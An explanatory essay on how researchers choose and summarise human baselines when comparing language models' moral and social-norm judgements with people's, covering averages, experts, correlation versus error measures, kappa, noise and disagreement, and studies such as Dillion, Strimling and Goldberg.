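# Choosing the human baseline when comparing the value judgements of language models and people

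## What can a model's value judgements be compared with?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text how to produce more. People ask these chatbots whether they owe a sister an apology, or whether a manager treated a colleague fairly. The replies often contain value judgements, which are verdicts or ratings on whether something is right, fair, appropriate or good. A growing number of studies try to measure how well models make such judgements, and the best-known results are that a model matches or surpasses people.

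Most of these studies share a design. The researchers collect a set of cases, usually short written scenarios, and put each case to some people and to the model. Everyone gives a choice ("wrong" or "not wrong") or a rating on a scale, and the researchers score how close the model's answers are to the people's. They use people's answers because value judgements, unlike arithmetic problems, rarely have an answer key that everyone accepts. The researchers therefore have to decide which people to use and how to summarise their answers. Those two decisions determine the human baseline, which is the human judgements, and the way of summarising them, against which the researchers score the model.

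### The candidates

A common baseline is the population average, meaning the mean rating or majority verdict of a sample of people. It suits studies that test whether a model reproduces a group's overall view.

With an individual baseline, researchers score each person separately, on the same measure as the model, and see where the model would rank among them. Skorski and Landowska (2025) did this in *Beyond Human Judgment* for detecting moral content in texts. They had labels from nearly 700 people on more than 100,000 texts, and the models they tested typically ranked in the top 25% of the people. To score people and models, they still needed reference labels, which they estimated with a statistical model of the labellers' disagreements. Earlier work had often treated the majority label as true.

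Experts, such as moral philosophers or clinical ethicists, are a third option. They make sense as a baseline when the model would replace specialist advice. Another option is the people who now make the decision, such as content moderators or benefits officials. They may be neither typical of the public nor trained in ethics, but finding out what would change if a model took over their work requires comparing it with them.

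The last baseline is the idealised judge, a hypothetical person who is fully informed and impartial and makes no errors of reasoning. It is the baseline for the claim that a model's judgements are good, rather than popular or customary. Researchers can only approximate this standard, for instance by giving ordinary raters more facts, because no such judge is available and philosophers have long disagreed about what one would conclude.

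### One action, five raters

These baselines can differ widely. In an invented example, five people read that a nurse opened a patient's private letters, and rate how acceptable this was from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely). They answer 1, 2, 2, 9 and 9, and a model answers 5.

The mean of the five ratings is 4.6. The model's rating is 0.4 away from it, while the people's ratings are 2.6, 2.6, 3.6, 4.4 and 4.4 away. The model is therefore closer to the population average than any of the five people, and it ranks first on an individual baseline that uses the average as its reference. But nobody gave a rating within 3 points of the model's, because three people think the nurse did something close to unacceptable and two think she did almost nothing wrong.

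Suppose that only one of the five has training in medical ethics, and that she answered 9. The model's answer is 4 points below hers. Suppose also that the ward manager who decides such complaints today is one of the two people who answered 2. The model's answer is 3 points above his.

Finally, suppose the three low raters had missed that the patient had asked the nurse to read the letters aloud. Once they learn this, they all move to 8. The ratings are now 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, with a mean of 8.4, and the model's 5 is 3.4 away. A fair test would also give the model this fact, and its answer might change too. The informed mean is at best a step towards an idealised judge, since people can know everything relevant and still be biased or confused.

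The choice of summary statistic affects the comparison even when the people stay the same. The median of the original ratings is 2. If a rating below 5 counts as a vote against the nurse, the majority is against her, three to two. A second model that answered 2 would match the median and agree with the majority, but it would be 2.6 away from the mean.

Guides to AI evaluation ask researchers to disclose both choices. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises them to specify which human population is the reference. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks on human performance only to benchmarks that explain how they measured it, and the explanation should cover whether the people were an average or an expert group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks for the number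 of participants, and for a short justification if the human summary statistic is neither the mean nor the one reported for the model.

### Measuring closeness

With many cases in place of one, researchers need a measure that sums up closeness across all of them. Three kinds turn up constantly.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. A model that rates every case exactly 3 points lower than the people do still has a correlation of 1 with them.

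Mean absolute error catches that failure. It is the average distance between the model's ratings and the reference ratings, ignoring direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* the model's rating of a case and *h* the human reference for it. The model that is always 3 points low has an error of 3. But mean absolute error also has a weakness, because it can be low for a model that does not distinguish between cases. If people's average ratings of four cases are 4, 5, 5 and 6, a model that rates every case 5 has an error of only 0.5. Which measure is better depends on the use. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) distinguishes consistency, which is enough when only the ranking of cases matters, from agreement, which researchers need when they compare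 absolute values.

When the answers are labels, the obvious measure is the share of cases on which two raters give the same one. The trouble is that raters who label at random will also coincide some of the time. Agreement corrected for chance subtracts that part. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

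When two raters agree on 86 of 100 actions, their kappa still depends on how many actions each calls wrong. If each calls half of them wrong, chance alone would give 50 matches and kappa is 0.72. If each calls only 10 wrong, chance would give 82 matches, because both label most actions "fine", and kappa drops to 0.22. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing kappa values from different studies. The warning matters for moral scenarios, because one dataset may consist mostly of clear wrongs and another of hard dilemmas.

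Researchers also use these statistics to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how far people who label the same items agree with one another. This agreement can serve as a baseline. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts, a pool of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and several models rated the same 200 conversations, in which one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Across 21 rating questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

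The model may well be at expert level, as these figures suggest, but the 0.02 difference can't show that it is a better judge than an expert. Each expert was compared with one other expert, while the model was compared with the median of all three experts' ratings. The median is a steadier target because one person's odd rating has little effect on it.

### Why people differ

A score also depends on why the people in the baseline differ from one another. One reason is noise, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony define in the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise* as unwanted variability in professional judgements. They describe an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same data on one company and asked them to value it. The valuations of any two analysts differed by an average of 44%, far more than the firm's leaders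 had expected. Noise also occurs within one person, who may judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman stresses in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, because it is a statistical property of many judgements.

Sibony illustrates unwanted variation with two doctors who give different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Variation in value judgements is harder to classify. If the person who gave the nurse a 2 would have given her a 6 after a better night's sleep, the difference is noise. If he would give her a 2 every time, because he cares more about privacy than his neighbour does, the gap between him and his neighbour is disagreement, meaning a stable difference that would remain if each judged the case again. Kahneman and Sibony also count some stable differences as noise,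 such as those between a harsh and a lenient judge in the same court, because a defendant should get the same sentence from either. It is much harder to argue that two members of the public should be interchangeable in their views on privacy. We can't tell from the five ratings of the nurse which kind of variation they contain. That would take repeated ratings from the same people.

Bias is error in a constant direction. Averaging reduces noise, because errors that are too high cancel errors that are too low, but it doesn't reduce bias. The three raters who didn't know about the patient's request all gave ratings that were too low. Polling a thousand more people who didn't know about it would only make the low answer look more certain. These ratings count as errors only if the informed ratings are the right target. Researchers can find noise and disagreement by comparing people with each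 other or with themselves, but finding bias requires a standard outside the ratings.

### What existing studies compare models with

*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, gives the fullest count. It covers 69 papers, dated 2020 to mid-2025, that tested the ethical competence of language models. The number of papers doubled about every 14 months. All but one examined the model's verdicts on cases. A paper can appear in more than one row of the table below.

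| How the papers assess models | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compare verdicts with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Check consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Ask whether verdicts fall within reasonable bounds | 10 | 15% |
| Run a "moral Turing test" | 7 | 10% |

The reference standards in the first row range from crowdworkers' labels to expert judgements. Consistency checks need no human baseline, since they compare a model with itself. In a moral Turing test, people see human and machine answers without knowing which is which, and either guess the source or say which answer is morally better. People therefore provide some of the answers and also judge them.

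The people whose judgements form a reference standard are often a narrow group. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets and traced most of them to three older collections, built mainly from the discussion site Reddit and from crowdwork. Reddit's users skew young, male and North American. Samples can also be small. The lay baseline in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) came from 22 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, who responded to 12 scenarios. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls comparison with human responses the field's "gold standard" so far, but reports growing doubts about the integrity of data from such platforms.

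Snoswell and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which better sampling would not resolve. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, so researchers have to pool people's verdicts to get a single reference. Different ways of pooling give different answers, as the mean and the median did for the nurse. Pooled verdicts can also contradict each other even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three people agree that Ana wronged her friend only if her promise was binding and she had no excuse for breaking it. The first thinks both conditions hold, and condemns her. The second thinks the promise was binding but that she had an excuse. The third thinks she had no excuse but that the promise was never binding. Different majorities then hold that the promise was binding, that she had no excuse, and that she did not wrong her friend.

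Incoherence in a group's majority verdicts undermines a study's claim that its model is right, but not the narrower claim that the model predicts those verdicts. Clausen and colleagues point out that many researchers report "accuracy" against laypeople's labels, as if the labels were moral truth, when what they measured is "agreement".

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike and its mistakes are understandable. A range seems to fit better than a single point in a case where people split between 2 and 9. But it still needs a baseline, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends and whether it includes a 5 that none of the five raters would give.

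## What does agreement with the average person show?

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported one of the best-known early matches between a language model and the public in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). They took 464 short scenarios that people had already rated for five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They compared the ratings of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, with people's mean ratings on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and found a correlation of 0.95.

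The researchers checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios, and in one of the five datasets they found correlations above 0.93 for every age group and gender. They still described their result as just one anecdote. They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because so much depends on features that are plain in the text, such as a deliberate act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. The model did worse where intuitions competed. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model didn't, and it judged the killing of enemies in war more harshly than people did.

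GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but researchers still use the design, and a correlation of 0.95 is easy to misread.

### Same order, different ratings

The usual (Pearson) correlation between a model's ratings *m* and people's mean ratings *h* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

where a bar marks the average over all cases. Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset, which is why a model that is always 3 points low still scores 1. Dividing by the two spreads also removes any difference in how much of the scale the ratings cover, so a model can be too extreme about everything at no cost to its correlation. The table shows four invented models, each rating the same four actions from −4 to 4.

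| Rater | Steals a tip | Jumps a queue | Holds a door | Returns a wallet | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's mean | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Generous model | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Extreme model | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Two-rating model | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Misordered model | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

The generous model has a perfect correlation even though it rates queue-jumping as slightly good. The extreme model gives stealing a tip the lowest rating on the scale, the rating murder would get. The two-rating model only sorts good from bad, yet it has a correlation of 0.95. The misordered model comes closest to people's ratings but has the lowest correlation of the four.

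Real ratings can behave in a similar way. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of 30 of the 2023 scenarios with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, before rewording the scenarios to see whose ratings would change. For a man who stops his wife from leaving home, the people's mean was −3 and the model's was −3.98. For someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, the figures were 2.56 and 3.7. The first nine scenarios in the alphabetical list (five bad actions and four good ones) give a correlation of 0.99 and a mean absolute error of 1.1 points. The correlation is only 0.48 among the five bad actions and 0.37 among the four good ones. Nine scenarios are far too few to grade the model on, but it's clear that nearly all of the 0.99 comes from telling good actions from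 bad ones.

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied scenarios for the 2023 comparison, led a direct test of the problem, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), his team compared average ratings from 940 people with the predictions of two models for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models were GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. Their ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better. Exaggerating how good or bad actions were would not move neutral actions from the middle of the scale, so the models also seem to shift ratings upward.

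With this many raters, a mean can be precise enough for even a small difference to be statistically reliable, so the size of the differences matters as much as the count of 52.

Ohio State University also reports that one model used only nine different ratings across the 60 situations and the other used 16, against 57 in the human data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the contrast may come from comparing single answers with averages. The average of many whole-number ratings can fall on almost any decimal, whereas one person using a nine-point scale can't give more than nine different ratings. A better test would count how many different ratings individual people use. The clumping still matters in practice, since the models gave identical ratings to situations that people saw as very different.

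None of this matters to a psychologist who only wants to pick out the ten worst scenarios from a set of 60. But if a platform used the extreme model from the table to hide every post rated below −3, it would hide a post about stealing a tip that people rate −2 on average.

### The average that nobody holds

The ratings of the nurse showed that a model can be close to the mean and far from every person. The distance depends on how spread out people's ratings are. Suppose everyone rates one action 0, while half the people rate another action −3 and half rate it 3. Both means are 0, so a model that rates both actions 0 matches the average exactly, but its rating of the second action is 3 points away from every person's.

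A short identity separates the two cases. For any answer *a* and the ratings $h_1, \dots, h_N$ of *N* people,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(a-h_j)^2 = (a-\bar h)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(h_j-\bar h)^2$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the answer and each person's answer. The first term on the right is the squared distance between the answer and the people's mean, and a score against the average includes only this term. The last term is the spread of people's answers around their mean, which no single answer can reduce. This spread is 0 for the first action and 9 for the second.

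People's ratings often vary widely even when the scenarios are fairly clear. In those nine scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, the ratings had standard deviations between 1.2 and 2.0 points, all larger than the model's average distance from the mean.

Dillion and colleagues wrote that a model can act as only one participant, because it tends to collapse many views into "a single modal opinion". The modal, or most common, opinion is not always near the average. If half of people answer −3 and half answer 3, the mean is 0, and a model that gives either answer is 3 points away from it.

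The problem is easier to see with dilemmas. Nie, Zhang and colleagues, in *MoCa* (2023), took 62 moral dilemmas from four earlier papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. In one, an explosives expert can save a crowd only by dropping a heavy block on a teenager's head, and 72% of people called this permissible. The researchers classed each dilemma as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", where ambiguous meant that roughly 40% to 60% of people had said yes, and they classed the models' answers in the same way. GPT-3.5, apparently the same version that had reached 0.95, matched people's class on only 20% of the dilemmas, and no model in the study did better than 42%. Because 29 of the 62 dilemmas were ambiguous, a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%.

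The 20% is consistent with the 0.95, because the measure changed along with the scenarios. But it does mean that we can learn little from a good score on everyday wrongs and kindnesses about how a model will do where people are divided.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, scored models against the whole split of opinion. Their material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took posts from the second half of 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one as a neutral account. They then kept only the 7.2% that this model no longer identified as coming from the forum, to reduce the risk that models would repeat remembered verdicts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 for each dilemma. The researchers put every dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts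 on it, and measured

$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|$$

where *P* is the share of verdicts that call the conduct acceptable. If 60% of the people and 90% of the model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 0.30.

Across all dilemmas, the average gap was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.22 for a panel that pooled the answers of ten models from several companies, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models matched people well where at least 90% of people gave the same verdict. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the panel. In these dilemmas, even the best models often kept to one verdict, usually "acceptable".

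Some of this rise follows from the measure itself. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. A program that flips a coin would show the opposite pattern. So a growing gap means that the models' repeated answers don't divide as people's do, not that the models get contested dilemmas wrong. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since two groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by only about 0.10 on average. The rewriting may have contributed, though, because the commenters had read the original posts and the models hadn't, and a summary can easily lose the detail that people were arguing about.

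The average gap also fell, from 0.22 to 0.08, when the researchers added a few values, such as honesty or compassion, to the prompt for each dilemma. They sampled these values from the reasons people gave in dilemmas on the same topic. So the models could produce a human-like spread of verdicts, but only after someone had collected data on how people's reasons vary.

### Same verdict, different grounds

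Even on cases where nearly everyone agrees, models may reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations and only 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% for the models and 5.5% for people.

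Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, and had three people label each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. For three of the benchmark's five areas, people and models also chose the grounds for their verdict from a fixed list.

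In one item, the question is whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across all the items about duties and excuses. The people chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time, whereas the three models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

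The difference could affect judgements of new cases. Someone who rejects the driver's excuse as irrelevant should also reject "No because I borrowed this car", while someone who rejects it because theft is wrong might accept the borrower's excuse. Two raters can therefore agree on every item in a test and disagree on the next one. Nie and colleagues found something similar in their dilemmas, where models and people gave quite different weight to factors such as whether the harm was avoidable.

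People don't agree much about grounds either. When raters could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured their overlap as the number of principles both raters chose, divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one rater picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. In everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The difference is modest, and the 0.35 includes four open models, most of which matched the human verdicts less well. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence because it goes so consistently in one direction. But the human side of the comparison is five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and the reasons in a model's output may not be what produced its verdict.

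### How good is the case for the average?

Researchers still have sound reasons to use the average, mainly that it varies much less than any one person's rating. For several of the scenarios in Schröder and colleagues, people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so one person picked at random will typically be about that far from the population's mean. The mean of 100 people will typically be only 0.17 away, because averaging divides the random variation by the square root of the number of people.

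Averaging shrinks disagreement in the same way as it shrinks noise. The figure of 0.17 would be the same whether the 100 people all wavered around one view or held firm, opposing views. In the first case, the average is a cleaner version of what each person thinks, so a model that matches it has matched a view they all share. In the second, the model has matched only a midpoint between opposing views.

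Averages are also easy to reproduce, since a second team that samples the same population will find nearly the same means. Majority verdicts are less dependable when opinion is closely divided. If a population splits 55 to 45, most people in a random sample of 25 will hold the minority view about 31% of the time. For a random panel of three, the figure is about 43%. A model that disagrees with the majority of such a panel may therefore well agree with most of the public.

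Different populations can have different averages. In a study described by PsyPost, models underestimated how much people in most countries value equality and purity, and their answers overall were furthest from those of people in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The problem persisted when the researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. Dillion and colleagues found high correlations for each gender and age group, but these don't rule out differences between the groups. If older people rated every action a full point more harshly than younger people, a model could still correlate perfectly with both groups.

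The last argument for the average is that it counts everyone once, whereas asking a friend or an expert favours one person's view. But the average favours large groups over small ones. Imagine that 80 people who can walk and 20 wheelchair users rate someone who parks across a ramp for five minutes. Those who can walk all answer −1 and the wheelchair users all answer −4, so the mean is −1.6. A model that answers −1.6 is 0.6 points from the people who don't need the ramp and 2.4 points from the people who do. The wheelchair users' view may or may not deserve more weight here, but researchers who take the plain average have already decided not to give it any extra.

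### What a match supports

If a model's ratings have a low error against the human mean, its ratings of similar scenarios will probably be near the average that a new survey of the same population would find. A high correlation without a low error supports a forecast only of the order of the average ratings. Both kinds of forecast are useful. Dillion and colleagues proposed using models to try out ideas for hypotheses, pilot scenarios before a study, and provide an extra check on results from people. They added that data from models should shift a researcher's prior beliefs only slightly.

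Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, accept small shifts of this kind but point to a problem with anything stronger. Suppose a model gives a surprising answer to a new sort of scenario. People might share that judgement, or the model might have reacted to a detail that people would ignore. Researchers can't tell which until they ask people, and then they no longer need the model's forecast. Public opinion also changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. A model's training text comes from the past, so answers that matched people's when researchers measured them can stop matching even if the model stays the same.

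Matching the average person's judgements also does not make a model a typical person. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "treating LLMs as the average human" as an error of interpretation. The average summarises many people, and a model can reproduce it without resembling any of them in its reasons or in how it would answer the next question. Claims about how opinion divides or why people judge as they do need separate evidence.

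A match with the average also can't show that a model's judgements are right. In a town where most people approve of segregation, a model that matched the average would approve of it too. This baseline can't show that a model judges better than the public either, because perfect agreement gets the best score, and a model that disagreed with the public because it had noticed something they missed would score worse. When a study with this baseline reports that a model "surpasses" people, it can only mean that the model came closer to the average than individual people did.

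## Why can a model come closer to the group than almost any individual?

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) reported that one language model came closer to the average American view of everyday behaviour than any of 555 individual Americans. The human ratings came from a January 2023 survey with 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting or reading, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

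The researchers gave each scenario to four models five times and averaged each model's five answers. They then calculated the mean absolute error of each model and each person against the average human rating.

| Model | People beaten, decimal answers | People beaten, whole-number answers | Error, decimal answers | Error, whole-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
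| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The models could answer in decimals but people had to choose whole numbers, which put people at a disadvantage because an average is rarely a whole number. The researchers therefore also rounded the models' answers. The paper's abstract mixes the two versions, giving GPT-4.5's 100% from the decimal answers and the lower whole-number figures for the other three models. Rounding worsens the models' results by less than 0.1 points, so the use of decimals explains very little of their lead. The results also hardly changed when the researchers compared each person with each model on that person's own 50 scenarios, so the models' lead doesn't come from some people getting harder scenarios.

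### Two different questions

The people and the models answered different questions. People rated how appropriate each behaviour was. The models had instructions to imagine a number of people from the United States rating it, and "to estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give".

Suppose a participant, Dana, sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies and rates it 8. The average rating was 4.57, so her error is 3.4. She may know that most people are less relaxed about it, and if asked to guess the average, she might have said 5. The study would still count her as less accurate than the model on this scenario.

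Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend the comparison. They argue that a rating of social appropriateness reflects the norm a person believes others share more than it reflects the person's own preference. On this view, Dana's 8 is a poor estimate of the American norm.

The defence is plausible for much of this material. Someone who rates bringing a dog to a job interview is probably thinking about how the interviewers would react, since that is most of what makes it inappropriate. The defence would be far weaker for moral judgements, so even if it works for etiquette, researchers can't simply carry it over to studies of moral dilemmas. A person who condemns the nurse for opening a patient's letters isn't guessing what other people think, and usually wouldn't withdraw the judgement on learning that most people disagreed.

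The ratings fit the defence better in some scenarios than in others. The standard error of a scenario's average (roughly, how far the average would typically move with a new sample) ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. With 40 ratings per scenario, this implies standard deviations between about 0.3 and 3.4. Ratings spread evenly over all ten options would have a standard deviation of 2.9, so at 3.4 people crowded towards opposite ends of the scale. That would be strange if they were all estimating one shared norm, unless they pictured different things when they read the scenario.

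The researchers also cite work on pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. This work suggests that people keep track of what others think, but pluralistic ignorance can occur only if people's own judgements are distinct from their estimates of the group's.

In a later study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models about 30 scenarios in 90 societies. They first asked each model to predict the average rating, and then asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in that society. For three of the models, the average correlation with people's ratings across societies changed by less than 0.04 between the two wordings. For GPT-5.4 it rose by 0.10. The wording therefore seems to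 affect models fairly little, at least on this measure, but the defence requires that it have little effect on people.

A fair version of the study would ask both people and models both questions. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would rate the scenarios as before. The other half would predict the average of those ratings, ideally with a payment for accuracy, and the researchers would score these predictions the same way as the model's. If people's errors shrank to about the size of the model's, most of the model's lead would have come from being asked a different question. If their errors stayed as large as before, the model would be better than people at predicting the group. The models should also give their own ratings, from a prompt that doesn't mention respondents.

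Strimling and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same prediction task. The 2026 follow-up still compares models' predictions with people's own ratings.

### A crowd of five or six

Häggström (2025), in the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms*, finds the result all the more impressive because the game is "rigged in favor of humans", since what people typically say defines the right answers. That is true of people as a group, whose average has an error of zero by definition. For any one person, the rigging goes the other way. Let $\mu_i$ be the average rating of scenario *i*, $h_{ij}$ person *j*'s rating of it and $m_i$ the model's prediction. Then

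$$h_{ij} = \mu_i + d_{ij}, \qquad m_i = \mu_i + b_i$$

and the person's error is the size of *d*, while the model's error is the size of *b*. Everything that sets a person apart from the others goes into *d*, including strictness, taste, a careless click and a misread phrase. To win, the model only has to keep *b* smaller than that. It doesn't need any insight into manners that people lack.

Averaging is the simplest way to get a small error. If people's deviations are independent, the average of *k* people typically lies $1/\sqrt{k}$ times as far from $\mu$ as one person does. A model may achieve something similar because its training text comes from so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* adopts the working assumption that models are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", so that the more often people endorse a statement in the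 training data, the more likely a model is to accept it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a crowd GPT-4.5 matched. This is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a finding of the study. The median standard error of a scenario's average was 0.32. With 40 ratings, that implies a standard deviation of

$$0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.0$$

If ratings follow a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a typical person's error is about 1.6. The average of *k* people has an error of about $1.6/\sqrt{k}$. Setting this equal to GPT-4.5's error gives

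$$k \approx \left(\frac{1.6}{0.68}\right)^2 \approx 5.5$$

GPT-4.5 was therefore about as close to the population average as the average of five or six randomly chosen Americans. By the same calculation, the equivalent is about four people for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between three and four for Claude Sonnet 4.

The calculation treats the median scenario as typical, and assumes that people's deviations are independent and that the model's errors have the same bell shape as people's. The last assumption is doubtful, because GPT-4.5 made more very large errors than a bell curve would produce. Using squared errors would give those errors more weight and would probably give a smaller crowd. Two other corrections would make the crowd larger. The human averages are estimates from about 40 ratings, so even a perfect prediction of the whole population's average would have an error of about 0.26.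 Allowing for this raises the crowd to between six and seven. The figure of 40 is also slightly puzzling, since 555 people rating 50 scenarios each should give 50 ratings per scenario. With 50, the crowd would be seven before any other correction. All of these corrections leave the estimate close to "a handful of people".

A model can beat every individual and yet only match the average of a handful of people, because percentile ranks exaggerate small differences in error. Each person's score is an average over 50 scenarios, which evens out much of their luck and brings people's scores close together. If everybody had the same typical error of 1.6 and differed only by chance, nearly all the scores would fall between about 1.3 and 1.9. The average of two people, with an error of 1.1, would then beat more than 99% of individuals. Real people vary more than this. About 11 of the 555 had a lower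 error than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.87, and chance alone would almost never produce so many people that close to the group's average judgement. Some people may consistently make conventional judgements, or may have been given scenarios on which nearly everyone agreed.

Matching a small crowd is still useful. For a first guess at how Americans would rate a new scenario, a researcher will usually do better to ask one of these models for a prediction than to ask one American for a rating. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, so it clearly distinguished between the scenarios. Häggström cautions that the study measured a model's knowledge of norms, and that a model can know a norm without being inclined to follow it, as people often do.

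### Models that outperform their judges

Psychologists knew long before language models that a formula built to imitate a person can do better than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients appeared to be, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the formula's results correlated more strongly with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did.

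Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest. The formula still won in 72% of comparisons, so memorised cases don't explain its advantage.

His explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. They get bored, tired and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. The formula keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and drops the lapses. Goldberg made this exact with an equation from earlier work on judgement:

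$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

Each *r* is a correlation with the diagnosis. $R_s$ measures how well the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. *G* is the correlation between the formula's output and that best sum. *C* shows whether the psychologist picks up anything about the diagnosis that a weighted sum misses when departing from the formula.

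For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The formula's correlation with the diagnosis is then 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, multiplying by $R_s$ reduces this to 0.24, and departures from the formula that happened to be right add about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg reports. A judge whose departures were right more often would have a higher *C* and could beat the formula.

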